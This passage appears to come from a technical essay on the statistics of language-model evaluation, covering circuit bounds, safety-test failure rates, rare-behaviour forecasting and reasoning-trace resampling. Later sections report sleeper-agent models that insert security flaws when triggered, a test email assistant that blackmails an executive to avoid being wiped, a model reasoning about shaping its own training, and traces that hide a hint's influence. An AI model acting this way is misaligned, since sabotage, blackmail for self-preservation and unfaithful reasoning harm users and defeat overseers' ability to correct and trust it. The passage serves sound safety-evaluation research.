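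This shows that the circuits don't all behave alike, but it doesn't show that the model has many mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and these were right about 51% of the time, close to a coin toss between the two names. Two circuits that fail at the task will naturally fail on different examples. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on whether a few errors coincide. Testing whether the accurate circuits work through the same states, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, would address the objection more directly.

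The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues held the extraction settings fixed and varied the words, while Mahale varied the settings. Mahale's result so far covers one model and one task, and 52% of the surviving circuits came from a single evaluation metric because most candidates failed on the others.

### What a confidence bound covers

Asiaee offers a way to put reliable error bars on a circuit's average score. One such score is recovery. The evaluator starts from a corrupted prompt, restores the circuit's signals from the original prompt, and measures how much of the original behavior returns:

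Δ = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_original − g_corrupted)

Here g is the output measure, such as the difference between the two names' logits, and the method clips Δ to between 0 and 1. The evaluator declares in advance which prompts and interventions the claim is about, and the method bounds the average Δ over them. For a number of tests n that is fixed beforehand, the average is within this margin of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ:

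√[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

With 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.03. But evaluators often check results as they come in and stop when they like them, which invalidates this formula. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which hold at every n simultaneously. The simplest version widens the margin to 0.07. In a more efficient version, a hypothetical gambler bets against each possible value of the average, and a value is rejected once the gambler's money has grown by a factor of 1/δ, or 20. Because the recovery scores varied little, this version narrowed the margin to about 0.005.

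On GPT-2 small's IOI task, circuits with 3 to 13 attention heads recovered 96–97% of the behavior on average. The efficient version certified all five circuits at 95% or more, within 357 to 1,545 tests. Because circuits of very different sizes can all be certified, a certificate doesn't identify the right circuit. Asiaee makes this point and distinguishes estimating a score from identifying the causal structure.

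The bounds cover the error in estimating the average for the declared prompts, interventions and measure. Changing any of these can greatly change the result, even when both results are correct. In a test on a classifier of handwritten digits, a compressed version matched the original 98% of the time when the evaluator swapped about a tenth of its internal units between images, but 56% of the time when the evaluator swapped half of them.

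The bounds also don't describe how recovery varies between prompts. An average of 0.96 could mean 0.96 on every prompt, or full recovery on 96% of prompts and none on the other 4%. The method helps evaluators find prompts with poor recovery by letting them concentrate on suspected failures and then reweight the results so that the average stays correct. A claim about a particular group of prompts needs its own bound, with the permitted error δ divided among all the groups tested. If none of the declared prompts use a rare route, the circuit can omit that route even when every bound is correct.

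## Failure rates in safety tests

An average over prompts can also mislead when it describes what a model does rather than how it works. A typical safety test measures the share of a set of harmful requests that a model answers. The result, "it does the harmful thing p% of the time", is the simplest probabilistic explanation of a language model. As a surrogate, it assigns the same probability to every prompt, whatever the prompt contains.

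### Estimating the rate

Suppose a test has N prompts and K answers to each. The observed rate p̂ᵢ of prompt i is the share of its K answers that are harmful, and the average of these rates is the estimate of p. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger population. As with repeated runs of a simulation, the variance of the estimate then has two parts:

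Var(p̂) = (B + W/K) / N

B is the variance between the prompts' true rates, and W is the average variance within a prompt. More answers per prompt reduce only the second term.

For example, a test might have 1,000 prompts with 50 answers each. If every prompt has a failure rate of 2%, B is zero and the 95% margin is ±0.12 percentage points. If the model always fails on 2% of the prompts and never on the others, W is zero and the margin is ±0.87 points, the same as with one answer per prompt. Treating the 50,000 answers as independent, which Miller warns against, would give ±0.12 points in both cases. Prompts can also be related, for instance when a test contains several versions of one request. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the margin of error on a reading test with many questions per passage.

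An evaluator has to estimate B and W from a limited number of answers, and the observed rates exaggerate B. With few answers per prompt, luck makes the observed rates differ even if the true rates are identical. The correction is to subtract the part that luck explains:

W = average over prompts of Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − p̂ᵢ)² / (K − 1)

B = Var(p̂ᵢ) − W/K

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if answer j to prompt i is harmful and 0 if it is not. With two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and a true rate of 2% everywhere, about 39 prompts fail once and perhaps one fails twice. The observed rates have a variance of about 0.0098. W is 0.0196, so W/K is also 0.0098 and B comes out at zero, as it should. Without the correction, half of the total variance would seem to lie between prompts. (B can come out slightly negative by chance, which an evaluator can read as zero.)

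Adding prompts doesn't remove this error, because each prompt contributes the same bias. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on a mathematics benchmark, with five answers per question. The uncorrected estimate of the variance between questions was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

The share of the variance that lies between prompts, B/(B + W), is called the intraclass correlation. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose publishing it alongside accuracy. On the hardest questions of GAIA, a test that requires tools such as web search, the intraclass correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o, so 70% of the variance was between runs on the same question. For GPT-5 it was 0.63. Some of the variation between runs may come from different search results, which change the model's input.

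Mustahsan and colleagues class a correlation below 0.5 as poor reliability, but that label doesn't suit safety tests. A model that fails 2% of the time on every prompt has a correlation of zero because its failure rate doesn't vary between prompts, even if nothing is wrong with the test.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Miller gives the example of true/false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so the variance within questions falls to zero and the variance between them rises to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. Wang observed a similar shift when comparing models on a code-reasoning test. Variation between questions dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and variation within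 them at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

### Uneven rates

The share of prompts that fail under repeated tries depends on how failure rates are distributed across prompts as well as on their average. If every prompt has a 2% failure rate, 36% of prompts have not failed after 50 tries, as in the earlier example, and about 0.004% have not failed after 500.

Statisticians often describe uneven rates with a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) and whose mean is α/(α + β). Beta(1,49) also has a mean of 2%. Half of its prompts have a rate below 1.4%, while the riskiest tenth all have rates above 4.6% and produce about a third of the failures. The share that has not failed after k tries is:

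∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ · 49(1 − p)⁴⁸ dp = 49/(49 + k)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the formula for other Beta distributions. The table compares both cases with a model that always fails on 2% of the prompts.

| Share of prompts that have not failed | 1 try | 50 tries | 500 tries | 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every prompt | 98% | 36% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| Beta(1,49) | 98% | 49% | 9% | 1% |
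| Always on 2% of prompts, never on the rest | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A test with one answer per prompt measures only the first column. If failure rates follow a Beta(1,49) distribution, an evaluator who assumes they are all equal will overestimate how many prompts fail within 500 tries. The evaluator will also miss the worst prompts, about 6 in 1,000, which have failure rates above 10%.

The variance split is not sensitive to this kind of unevenness. The intraclass correlation of a Beta distribution is 1/(α + β + 1), which is 1/51 for Beta(1,49), so 98% of the variance lies within prompts. By that measure, Beta(1,49) is almost indistinguishable from equal rates, yet after 500 tries per prompt, more than 2,000 times as many prompts have no failures as under equal rates. When failures are rare, an evaluator needs the distribution of failure rates as well as the variance split.

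It takes many answers to see that distribution. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a standard formula for the reliability of an average of n runs, which is the share of the variance in the averages that reflects real differences:

ρₙ = n · ICC / (1 + (n − 1) · ICC)

With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1/51, an evaluator needs 50 answers per prompt before half of the variance in the observed failure rates comes from real differences between prompts. A ranking of prompts by risk after five answers each would mostly reflect chance.

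A prompt can produce 50 answers without a failure and still be unsafe. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), which predicts success on mathematics problems, fits one Beta distribution to all the problems and then updates it with each problem's own results. If the same method starts with Beta(1,49) for a prompt's failure rate, 50 tries without a failure update it to Beta(1,99), which has a mean failure rate of 1%. The chance of at least one failure in the next 50 tries is then 50/149, or 34%.

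### Power laws from repeated tries

For large k, the Beta(1,49) share is close to 49/k, so ten times as many tries leave about a tenth as many prompts without a harmful answer. This is a power law, although the chance that any single prompt still has no harmful answer falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use this contrast in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* to explain a puzzle in earlier experiments. Other researchers had given models many attempts at mathematics problems and at harmful requests (where a harmful answer counts as a success), and found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. When the average success rate is close to 1, its negative logarithm is nearly equal to the share of prompts without a success.

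Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each prompt separately and found exponential curves. They then proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of single-try rates behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, and that, under mild conditions, only such a density produces this law. For a Beta distribution, b equals α. At each k, the curve depends on prompts with rates of roughly 1/k, and it follows a power law because some prompts always have still lower rates.

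For one model, Llama 3 8B, the curve fell faster than a power law because every harmful request succeeded within the allowed attempts, leaving no tail of very low success rates. These experiments varied the input across attempts at the same request, so the rates per request mix the model's own randomness with differences between inputs.

Evaluators want to predict the curve from a few answers per prompt. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that a straight line through the early part of the curve often predicts success rates above 100%. They also found that the method of Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the observed rates into bins before fitting a distribution, gives too much weight to very low rates. It therefore underestimates how many prompts will fail, which makes a model look safer than it is.

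Their alternative fits the Beta distribution to the raw counts. If prompt i failed sᵢ times in bᵢ tries, the probability of that result is:

C(bᵢ, sᵢ) · Be(α + sᵢ, β + bᵢ − sᵢ) / Be(α, β)

C counts the ways to choose which tries fail, and Be is the beta function. The evaluator picks the α and β that make the full set of observed counts most likely. Kazdan and colleagues also direct more of the tries to the prompts with the fewest failures so far, because those prompts determine the far end of the curve. They checked the predictions against 10,000 attempts per prompt, and their method was more accurate than the older ones for nearly all the models and budgets they tried.

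The method still assumes that a Beta distribution fits. Under any Beta distribution, every prompt eventually produces a failure if it is sampled enough times. If some prompts have a failure rate of zero, as in the last row of the table, the prediction for very large k will be wrong. A small sample isn't enough to distinguish a rate of zero from one in a million.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

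A deployed model receives far more prompts than any test contains, and some will be riskier than all of the test prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how risky. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, they assume that for large n:

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−c)

The constants C and c are estimated from the ten test prompts with the highest failure probabilities. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. Multiplying by 2/3 again gives 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000, a probability of about 0.2%, and doing so once more gives 1.78 for one prompt in 100,000, or about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would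 almost certainly have found no failures.

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts, based on the ten highest probabilities in each test, were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test prompts, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the top-ten method. A 50-fold error is large, but it may be tolerable for judging whether a risk is nearer to one in a billion or one in a hundred.

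Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes a single forward pass to compute. This measure misses other answers with the same content. In a smaller experiment that counted sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The total risk can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. The chance of at least one failure in n different prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance of failure on prompt i. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

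Measuring such small probabilities by counting takes an impractical number of answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling instead. They draw answers from an altered model that produces harmful ones more often, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The average weight across all answers, counting harmless ones as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

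### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters change their response to the same harmful request. Each model received 876 requests, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once across the 20 runs for 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model.

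Those figures mix different temperatures, which are different systems. With the temperature fixed, only the seed varies:

| Requests whose label changed across five seeds | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |

The seed has no effect on greedy decoding, so the changes at temperature zero must come from rounding or from the judge. Larsen attributes at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 to the judge alone. Two judges agreed on 89% of the answers they both labeled. An inconsistent judge adds to the variance within prompts and makes the model look more random than it is. An evaluator can measure this added variance by having the judge grade the same answer twice.

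Five runs also often miss rare failures. If a model answers a harmful request 2% of the time, there is only a 10% chance that it will do so in five runs. Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, because that is enough for the majority label to settle. But the majority label describes the model's usual response, and safety tests are often meant to find rare ones. With a 2% failure rate, three runs will show no failures 94% of the time.

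Instability was concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the majority label appeared in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs for 89% of the requests about copyright, but for none of the 15 about self-harm. A surrogate given the topic can therefore predict which requests will be unstable, though not what the model will do on a particular run.

Sampling many answers instead of taking one fixed answer has a much larger effect. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models and compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

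| Requests with at least one harmful answer | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models from Meta and Alibaba that tie at 1.6% are ten percentage points apart after 10,000 samples. However, small errors by the judge can greatly change the second column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if the model never failed. The judge was probably more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, because Olmo's figure is low.

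Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) use results like these in *Stochastic CHAOS* to argue against making deterministic output the default. A language model defines a distribution over answers, and testing only one answer per prompt can miss the unsafe ones. If a model's first token begins a refusal with probability 0.51 and a harmful answer with probability 0.49, greedy decoding always refuses, while sampling at temperature 1 gives a harmful answer about half the time. Joshi and colleagues want evaluators to check that the distribution of answers is stable rather than require identical answers.

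The argument is sound against tests that use one greedy answer to judge a model that people will run with sampling. It is weaker against the order-preserving kernels from Thinking Machines Lab, which Joshi and colleagues also criticize. Those kernels make the answer for each seed repeatable, but an evaluator can still draw 10,000 seeds. If a company deploys a model only with greedy decoding, users rarely see the model's other possible answers, so a greedy test is the right test for that system.

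### Hidden conditions that look like chance

A model that misbehaves in 2% of safety tests may be responding to a specific condition rather than failing at random. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave only under a certain condition. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and tended to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Training the models to behave well on prompts that had provoked the bad behavior sometimes taught them to recognize their trigger more precisely.

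If a developer tests such a model in 2023 with prompts of which 2% mention 2024, and the model always fails on those, the measured failure rate is 2%. If the developer thinks these failures are random, they might accept the risk, or have the model answer again whenever a filter catches a flaw. But in 2024 nearly every prompt mentions that year, so the failure rate approaches 100% and answering again doesn't help. Running each test prompt several times would have shown that the failures weren't random, because the same prompts would have failed every time.

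Conditions can also matter in models that nobody has tampered with. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such jumps somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

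These differences come from the surrogate's ignorance, since the wording is part of the input. They look like randomness in the model to someone who records what a user asked for but not the exact words. Unlike the sleeper agent's trigger, the wording changes only the probability of a harmful answer. When that probability is 28%, the model still refuses or gives a harmless answer most of the time, so both kinds of uncertainty are present.

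### Chance that looks like a hidden condition

With only one answer per prompt, an analyst can easily make the opposite mistake and see a pattern in random failures. If a model fails 2% of the time on every prompt, a test of 1,000 prompts produces about 20 failures. Suppose the analyst looks for what those 20 prompts have in common by checking 100 irrelevant features, such as a question mark or a mention of money, each present in a tenth of all prompts. Each feature should appear in about two of the 20, but the probability that at least one appears in six or more is about two thirds. The analyst may then mistake that feature for a trigger. A filter based on it would block a tenth of all prompts and prevent only about a tenth of the failures.

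Rerunning the 20 failed prompts once would usually show whether a hidden condition always causes the failure. If it does, all 20 fail again. If all prompts have the same failure rate, the expected number of repeat failures is 0.4. If the rates follow Beta(1,49), a prompt that has failed once has an average rate of 2/51, so the expected number is 0.8. Distinguishing these last two cases takes more runs. With 50 new answers to each of the 20 prompts, the expected total is 20 failures if the rates are equal and 39 if they follow Beta(1,49).

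The same effect can make a useless fix look successful. A developer changes the model, retests the 20 prompts that failed and sees no failures. If every prompt has the same 2% failure rate, this happens 67% of the time even when the change did nothing. For a fair comparison, the developer can run the old model again on the same prompts or test both versions on new ones.

### Triggers that no test prompt contains

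Running the same prompts repeatedly shows only how the model behaves on those prompts. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of not including it, whether the evaluator runs each prompt once or 10,000 times. A test needs about 300,000 different prompts to have a 95% chance of including the trigger.

When none of m randomly chosen prompts contains a trigger, the evaluator can be 95% confident that triggers appear in fewer than about 3/m of prompts from the same population. For 1,000 prompts that is 0.3%, which could still mean nearly 3,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million prompts a day. The bound no longer applies if the population changes, for example when an attacker who knows the trigger includes it in every prompt.

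Forecasts from the riskiest test prompts have the same weakness. They extend the pattern of the top ten probabilities beyond the test, but prompts with a trigger form a separate group. In the example above, the forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts was about 0.2%. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger that always causes failure, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, and the forecast would then be the same. But a set of 10,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and leave changes in that distribution to future work.

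Researchers can also examine a model's internals instead of waiting for it to fail. In April 2024, in a follow-up to the sleeper-agent study, Anthropic researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, using examples unrelated to the triggers. The classifiers almost perfectly separated prompts that set off the bad behavior from those that did not. Such a classifier can detect the trigger when it first appears in use, but it can't find the trigger beforehand. Behavior that researchers deliberately trained into a model may also be easier to detect than behavior that arises by itself. An auditor could search for the trigger beforehand by comparing the model's neurons with those of an earlier version, as Shone and Dunlap did.

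## Reasoning traces as explanations of a decision

Reasoning models write out their work on a task before they answer or act. Readers often treat this text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, as the explanation of what the model does next. People who can't examine a model's activations can often still read its trace. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe an example from the safety organization Apollo Research in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. In transcripts of standard tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions might influence later training. A model with bad goals could use such reasoning to protect those goals.

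A reasoning trace is one sample from the distribution of traces a model could produce for a prompt. Suppose a model blackmails someone in a test after writing that it wants to survive. Another run on the same prompt might give a different reason, or end without blackmail. A model that blackmails in 5% of its runs and one that does so in 95% can both produce this trace, so a single trace doesn't show whether the behavior is rare or typical. Running the prompt many times measures how often the model blackmails, but not which parts of the reasoning influenced the decision.

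### Sampling again from the middle of a trace

An analyst can measure the effect of one sentence by cutting the trace just before it and sampling many continuations, then doing the same with a cut just after it. The earlier text is identical, so any difference in outcomes beyond sampling error is due to the sentence. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced this kind of resampling for single tokens, and *Thought Anchors* (2025) applied it to sentences, with 100 continuations in each condition. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) use it in *Thought Branches* to study decisions that matter for safety.

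Some of the new continuations begin with a sentence that means nearly the same as the original. Including them would hide the original's effect, so the method uses a program that compares sentences to keep only continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning. The original sentence's importance is the divergence between the outcomes with and without it, calculated with natural logarithms. For example, if 70% of continuations end in blackmail with the sentence and 40% without it, the divergence is 0.19.

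In the main case study, an AI email assistant at a fictional company learns from its inbox that an executive plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Macar and colleagues ran four open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B, at temperature 0.7. For each model, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

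### Reasons that return after removal

By this first measure, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. But deleting a sentence often doesn't remove its content, because the model writes the same thing again a few lines later.

Macar and colleagues therefore remove the sentence repeatedly. They resample from the sentence and search the new continuation for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds that its content survives. A second measure, "counterfactual++ importance", counts only continuations in which the content never returns.

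Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points if the blackmail rate is near 50%. Adding them to a trace also had almost no effect. Sentences that formed a plan were more important. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are closer to after-the-fact justifications than to causes.

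The second measure partly explains why plans score so high in importance, because it selects continuations by what they contain later. Suppose that removing a plan has no effect, so half of the continuations still end in blackmail, and that all of those restate the plan. None of the continuations without the plan end in blackmail, so the plan appears to have a huge effect. Such selection is more likely to exaggerate an effect than to hide one, so it is less of a problem for the small effect found for self-preservation.

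However, that result is about the model's statements, and its motive is harder to test. The emails announcing the wipe stay in the prompt in every condition, and they may affect what the model does even if it never writes about survival. To test their influence, a researcher would have to change the prompt. Macar and colleagues don't consider their finding definitive, since a model's internal representations may differ from what it writes.

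### Sentences written from outside

Earlier studies often edited traces by hand to see whether the model's behavior would change. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences the model itself produced at the same point. They sampled many next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. They also tried sentences from other models and from the same model's other traces.

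In the blackmail test and a similar one on whistleblowing, the three kinds of outside sentence usually changed the final outcome very little. Resampled sentences had larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behavior. The table shows how often the model continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there.

| Insertions with no effect on the next lines | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
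|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| From the same model's other traces | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at the same point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

Macar and colleagues attribute the difference in the first two columns to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites text that doesn't fit what came before. A weak response to a handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning has no influence. The pattern doesn't hold for mathematics, where the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

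### Influences that the trace leaves out

A trace may also omit something that affected the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They ran each version 100 times and picked 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

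Macar and colleagues then copied the first part of each trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, and they conclude that the hint slightly biases many steps, which they call "nudged reasoning".

A gradual rise is weak evidence by itself. When a trace ends in answer B, the model's continuations tend to reach B more often as it receives more of the trace, whether or not there was a hint. A comparison with unhinted traces that also ended in B would show how much the hint contributes. Macar and colleagues also found that the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% rarer in hinted traces. This is more direct evidence because it compares traces with and without the hint.

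### How many continuations an effect requires

Each rate in these experiments is an estimate from a limited number of continuations. With 100 continuations and a true rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The estimated effect of a sentence is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, and its 95% margin of error is about 14 points. A 30-point effect is easy to detect with 100 continuations in each condition, but a 5-point effect is not.

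| 95% margin for the difference | Continuations in each condition |
|---|---|
| ±14 points | 100 |
| ±10 points | 190 |
| ±5 points | 770 |
| ±2 points | 4,800 |
| ±1 point | 19,200 |

Even with these numbers, an analyst would have about a 50% chance of missing an effect exactly as large as the margin. An analyst who tests every sentence in a long trace will also find some effects that are due to chance, as in the search for features that failed prompts share.

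Sampling error affects divergences differently because they can't be negative, so the errors don't average out. Two sets of 100 continuations drawn from the same 50% distribution have an average divergence of about 0.01. The figures for self-preservation statements are several times smaller, so they probably either were calculated from more continuations or come mainly from points where the outcome was already almost certain and hardly any sentence could have had a large effect.

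*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the apparent change in a model's answer rates along a trace is noise. In one example, the estimated rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model jumped up and down throughout the trace when they were based on 20 continuations at each point. With 1,000 continuations per token, most of the jumps disappeared and only a few sharp changes remained. The disagreement between independent estimates shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n continuations, as sampling error should.

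To save samples, Bigelow and colleagues fit a model that locates the sharp changes and averages neighboring points between them. With 30 continuations per point, its estimates were as accurate as raw counts from about 100. But its estimates were slightly worse than the raw counts near the largest changes, and its 90% intervals contained the observed values only 48–64% of the time.

Another way to detect small effects is to combine many traces. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants with eight resumes. They generated 500 traces for each resume and each of four names, which suggested different genders and ethnicities. They resampled only once from each sentence and averaged the effects of similar sentences. For one resume, "But the question is whether to interview" raised the rate of positive decisions by 4.9 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no"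 comes before a negative decision 99% of the time but has almost no effect, because the earlier text has determined the answer. These averages are more precise than an estimate from one trace but, like the average scores in circuit discovery, they can hide differences between contexts.

Sampling more continuations of one trace does not measure how much traces differ. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), which examines the effects of shortening an agent's earlier reasoning, therefore keeps all continuations from the same source together when it calculates bootstrap intervals. In the blackmail study, claims about a model are based on 20 traces, however many continuations each one has. Those traces all ended in blackmail, so they may not represent the model's reasoning when it chose something else.

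### Uncertainty that disappears as the text grows

Instead of testing one sentence, an analyst can follow the likely answers through the whole trace. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define the distribution over final answers after the first k tokens of a trace:

pₖ(a) = P(final answer is a | prompt, first k tokens)

The trajectory is the sequence of answer distributions p₀, p₁, and so on to the end of the reasoning. It can be estimated by stopping at every 16th token, sampling 16 continuations from that point and counting the answers. In one example, the answer 12 is the most likely at first, but 18 overtakes it later. The entropy at each point wouldn't reveal this change, because a distribution with 90% on 12 and 10% on 18 has the same entropy as one with the percentages reversed.

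For a single outcome such as blackmail, the law of total variance shows how much of the initial uncertainty the text has settled:

p₀(1 − p₀) = E[pₖ(1 − pₖ)] + Var(pₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability of blackmail after k tokens, and the mean and variance are over the traces the model might write for this prompt. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that remains after k tokens, and the second is the part of the uncertainty that those tokens have resolved.

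Suppose a model blackmails in half of its runs, so the total variance of the outcome is 0.25. Half of its traces open with a search for leverage, and 90% of those end in blackmail. The other half open with a polite appeal, and 10% of those end in blackmail. Once the opening is known, the remaining variance is 0.09 in either case, so the opening accounts for the other 0.16, or 64% of the total. By the end of the trace, almost no variance remains.

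How much of the uncertainty counts as the model's own randomness therefore depends on how much of the trace is included in the input. The whole 0.25 is the model's own randomness if the input is the prompt alone, but only 0.09 is if the input also includes the opening. A monitor that could read the opening but still predicted 50% would make the same mistake as the Markov chain that left out the phone call, because part of its uncertainty would be ignorance.

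Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues computed trajectories for 16 open models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. They measured how many answers stayed plausible, how often the leading answer changed, how far the distribution moved, and when one answer reached 80% and stayed there. In the most accurate combinations of model and task, fewer answers stayed plausible, the leading answer changed less often, and the model committed to an answer earlier. On every measure, traces from the same model on the same task varied more than the averages of different models did.

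With 16 continuations per point, some of this variation is sampling error. The standard error is 12.5 percentage points at a rate of 50%. If two answers each had a true probability of 50% throughout a trace, the estimated distribution would still move by about 14 points per step on average. The leading answer, counting ties as a separate state, would appear to change at 64% of steps. Sampling error is smaller when one answer dominates, so accurate models would look steadier even if no model's true distribution changed. The same problem affects the finding that the distribution moves more at a higher temperature, because a higher temperature also spreads the answers out, which increases sampling error.

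A method that takes less computation is to cut the trace and make the model answer immediately. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence, using traces in which the reasoning had raised the model's confidence substantially. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on mathematics problems, the largest rise in confidence after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The position of this jump depended mainly on the model. It came after 13–23% of the trace for a Gemma 4 model and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

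Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the jump has little or no influence on the answer. When they altered half of the numbers before the jump, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 27% of runs, compared with 72% when they altered half of the numbers after it. The later text matters less, but changing it still altered the answer in more than a quarter of runs.

Forced answers and resampled continuations can give very different results at the same point in a trace. Halfway through a long multiplication, a model forced to answer immediately may guess wrong even if all 100 resampled continuations would reach the correct product. The forced answer shows what the model can produce from the work done so far. A monitor trying to predict an action needs the continuations, because they show where the trace is likely to lead.

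### Text and the computation behind it

Resampling measures how text affects behavior, but it doesn't necessarily reveal the internal computation, which may determine an answer before the text mentions it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. On questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer much earlier than a language model that read only the text could. On harder science questions, both predictors improved at about the same rate as the trace went on.

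If a question is easy, resampling the trace from any point would probably give the same answer. This would correctly show that no sentence changed the answer, but not how the network arrived at it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe could predict whether a model would use a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction reversed this decision in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The new trace often justified the reversed decision.

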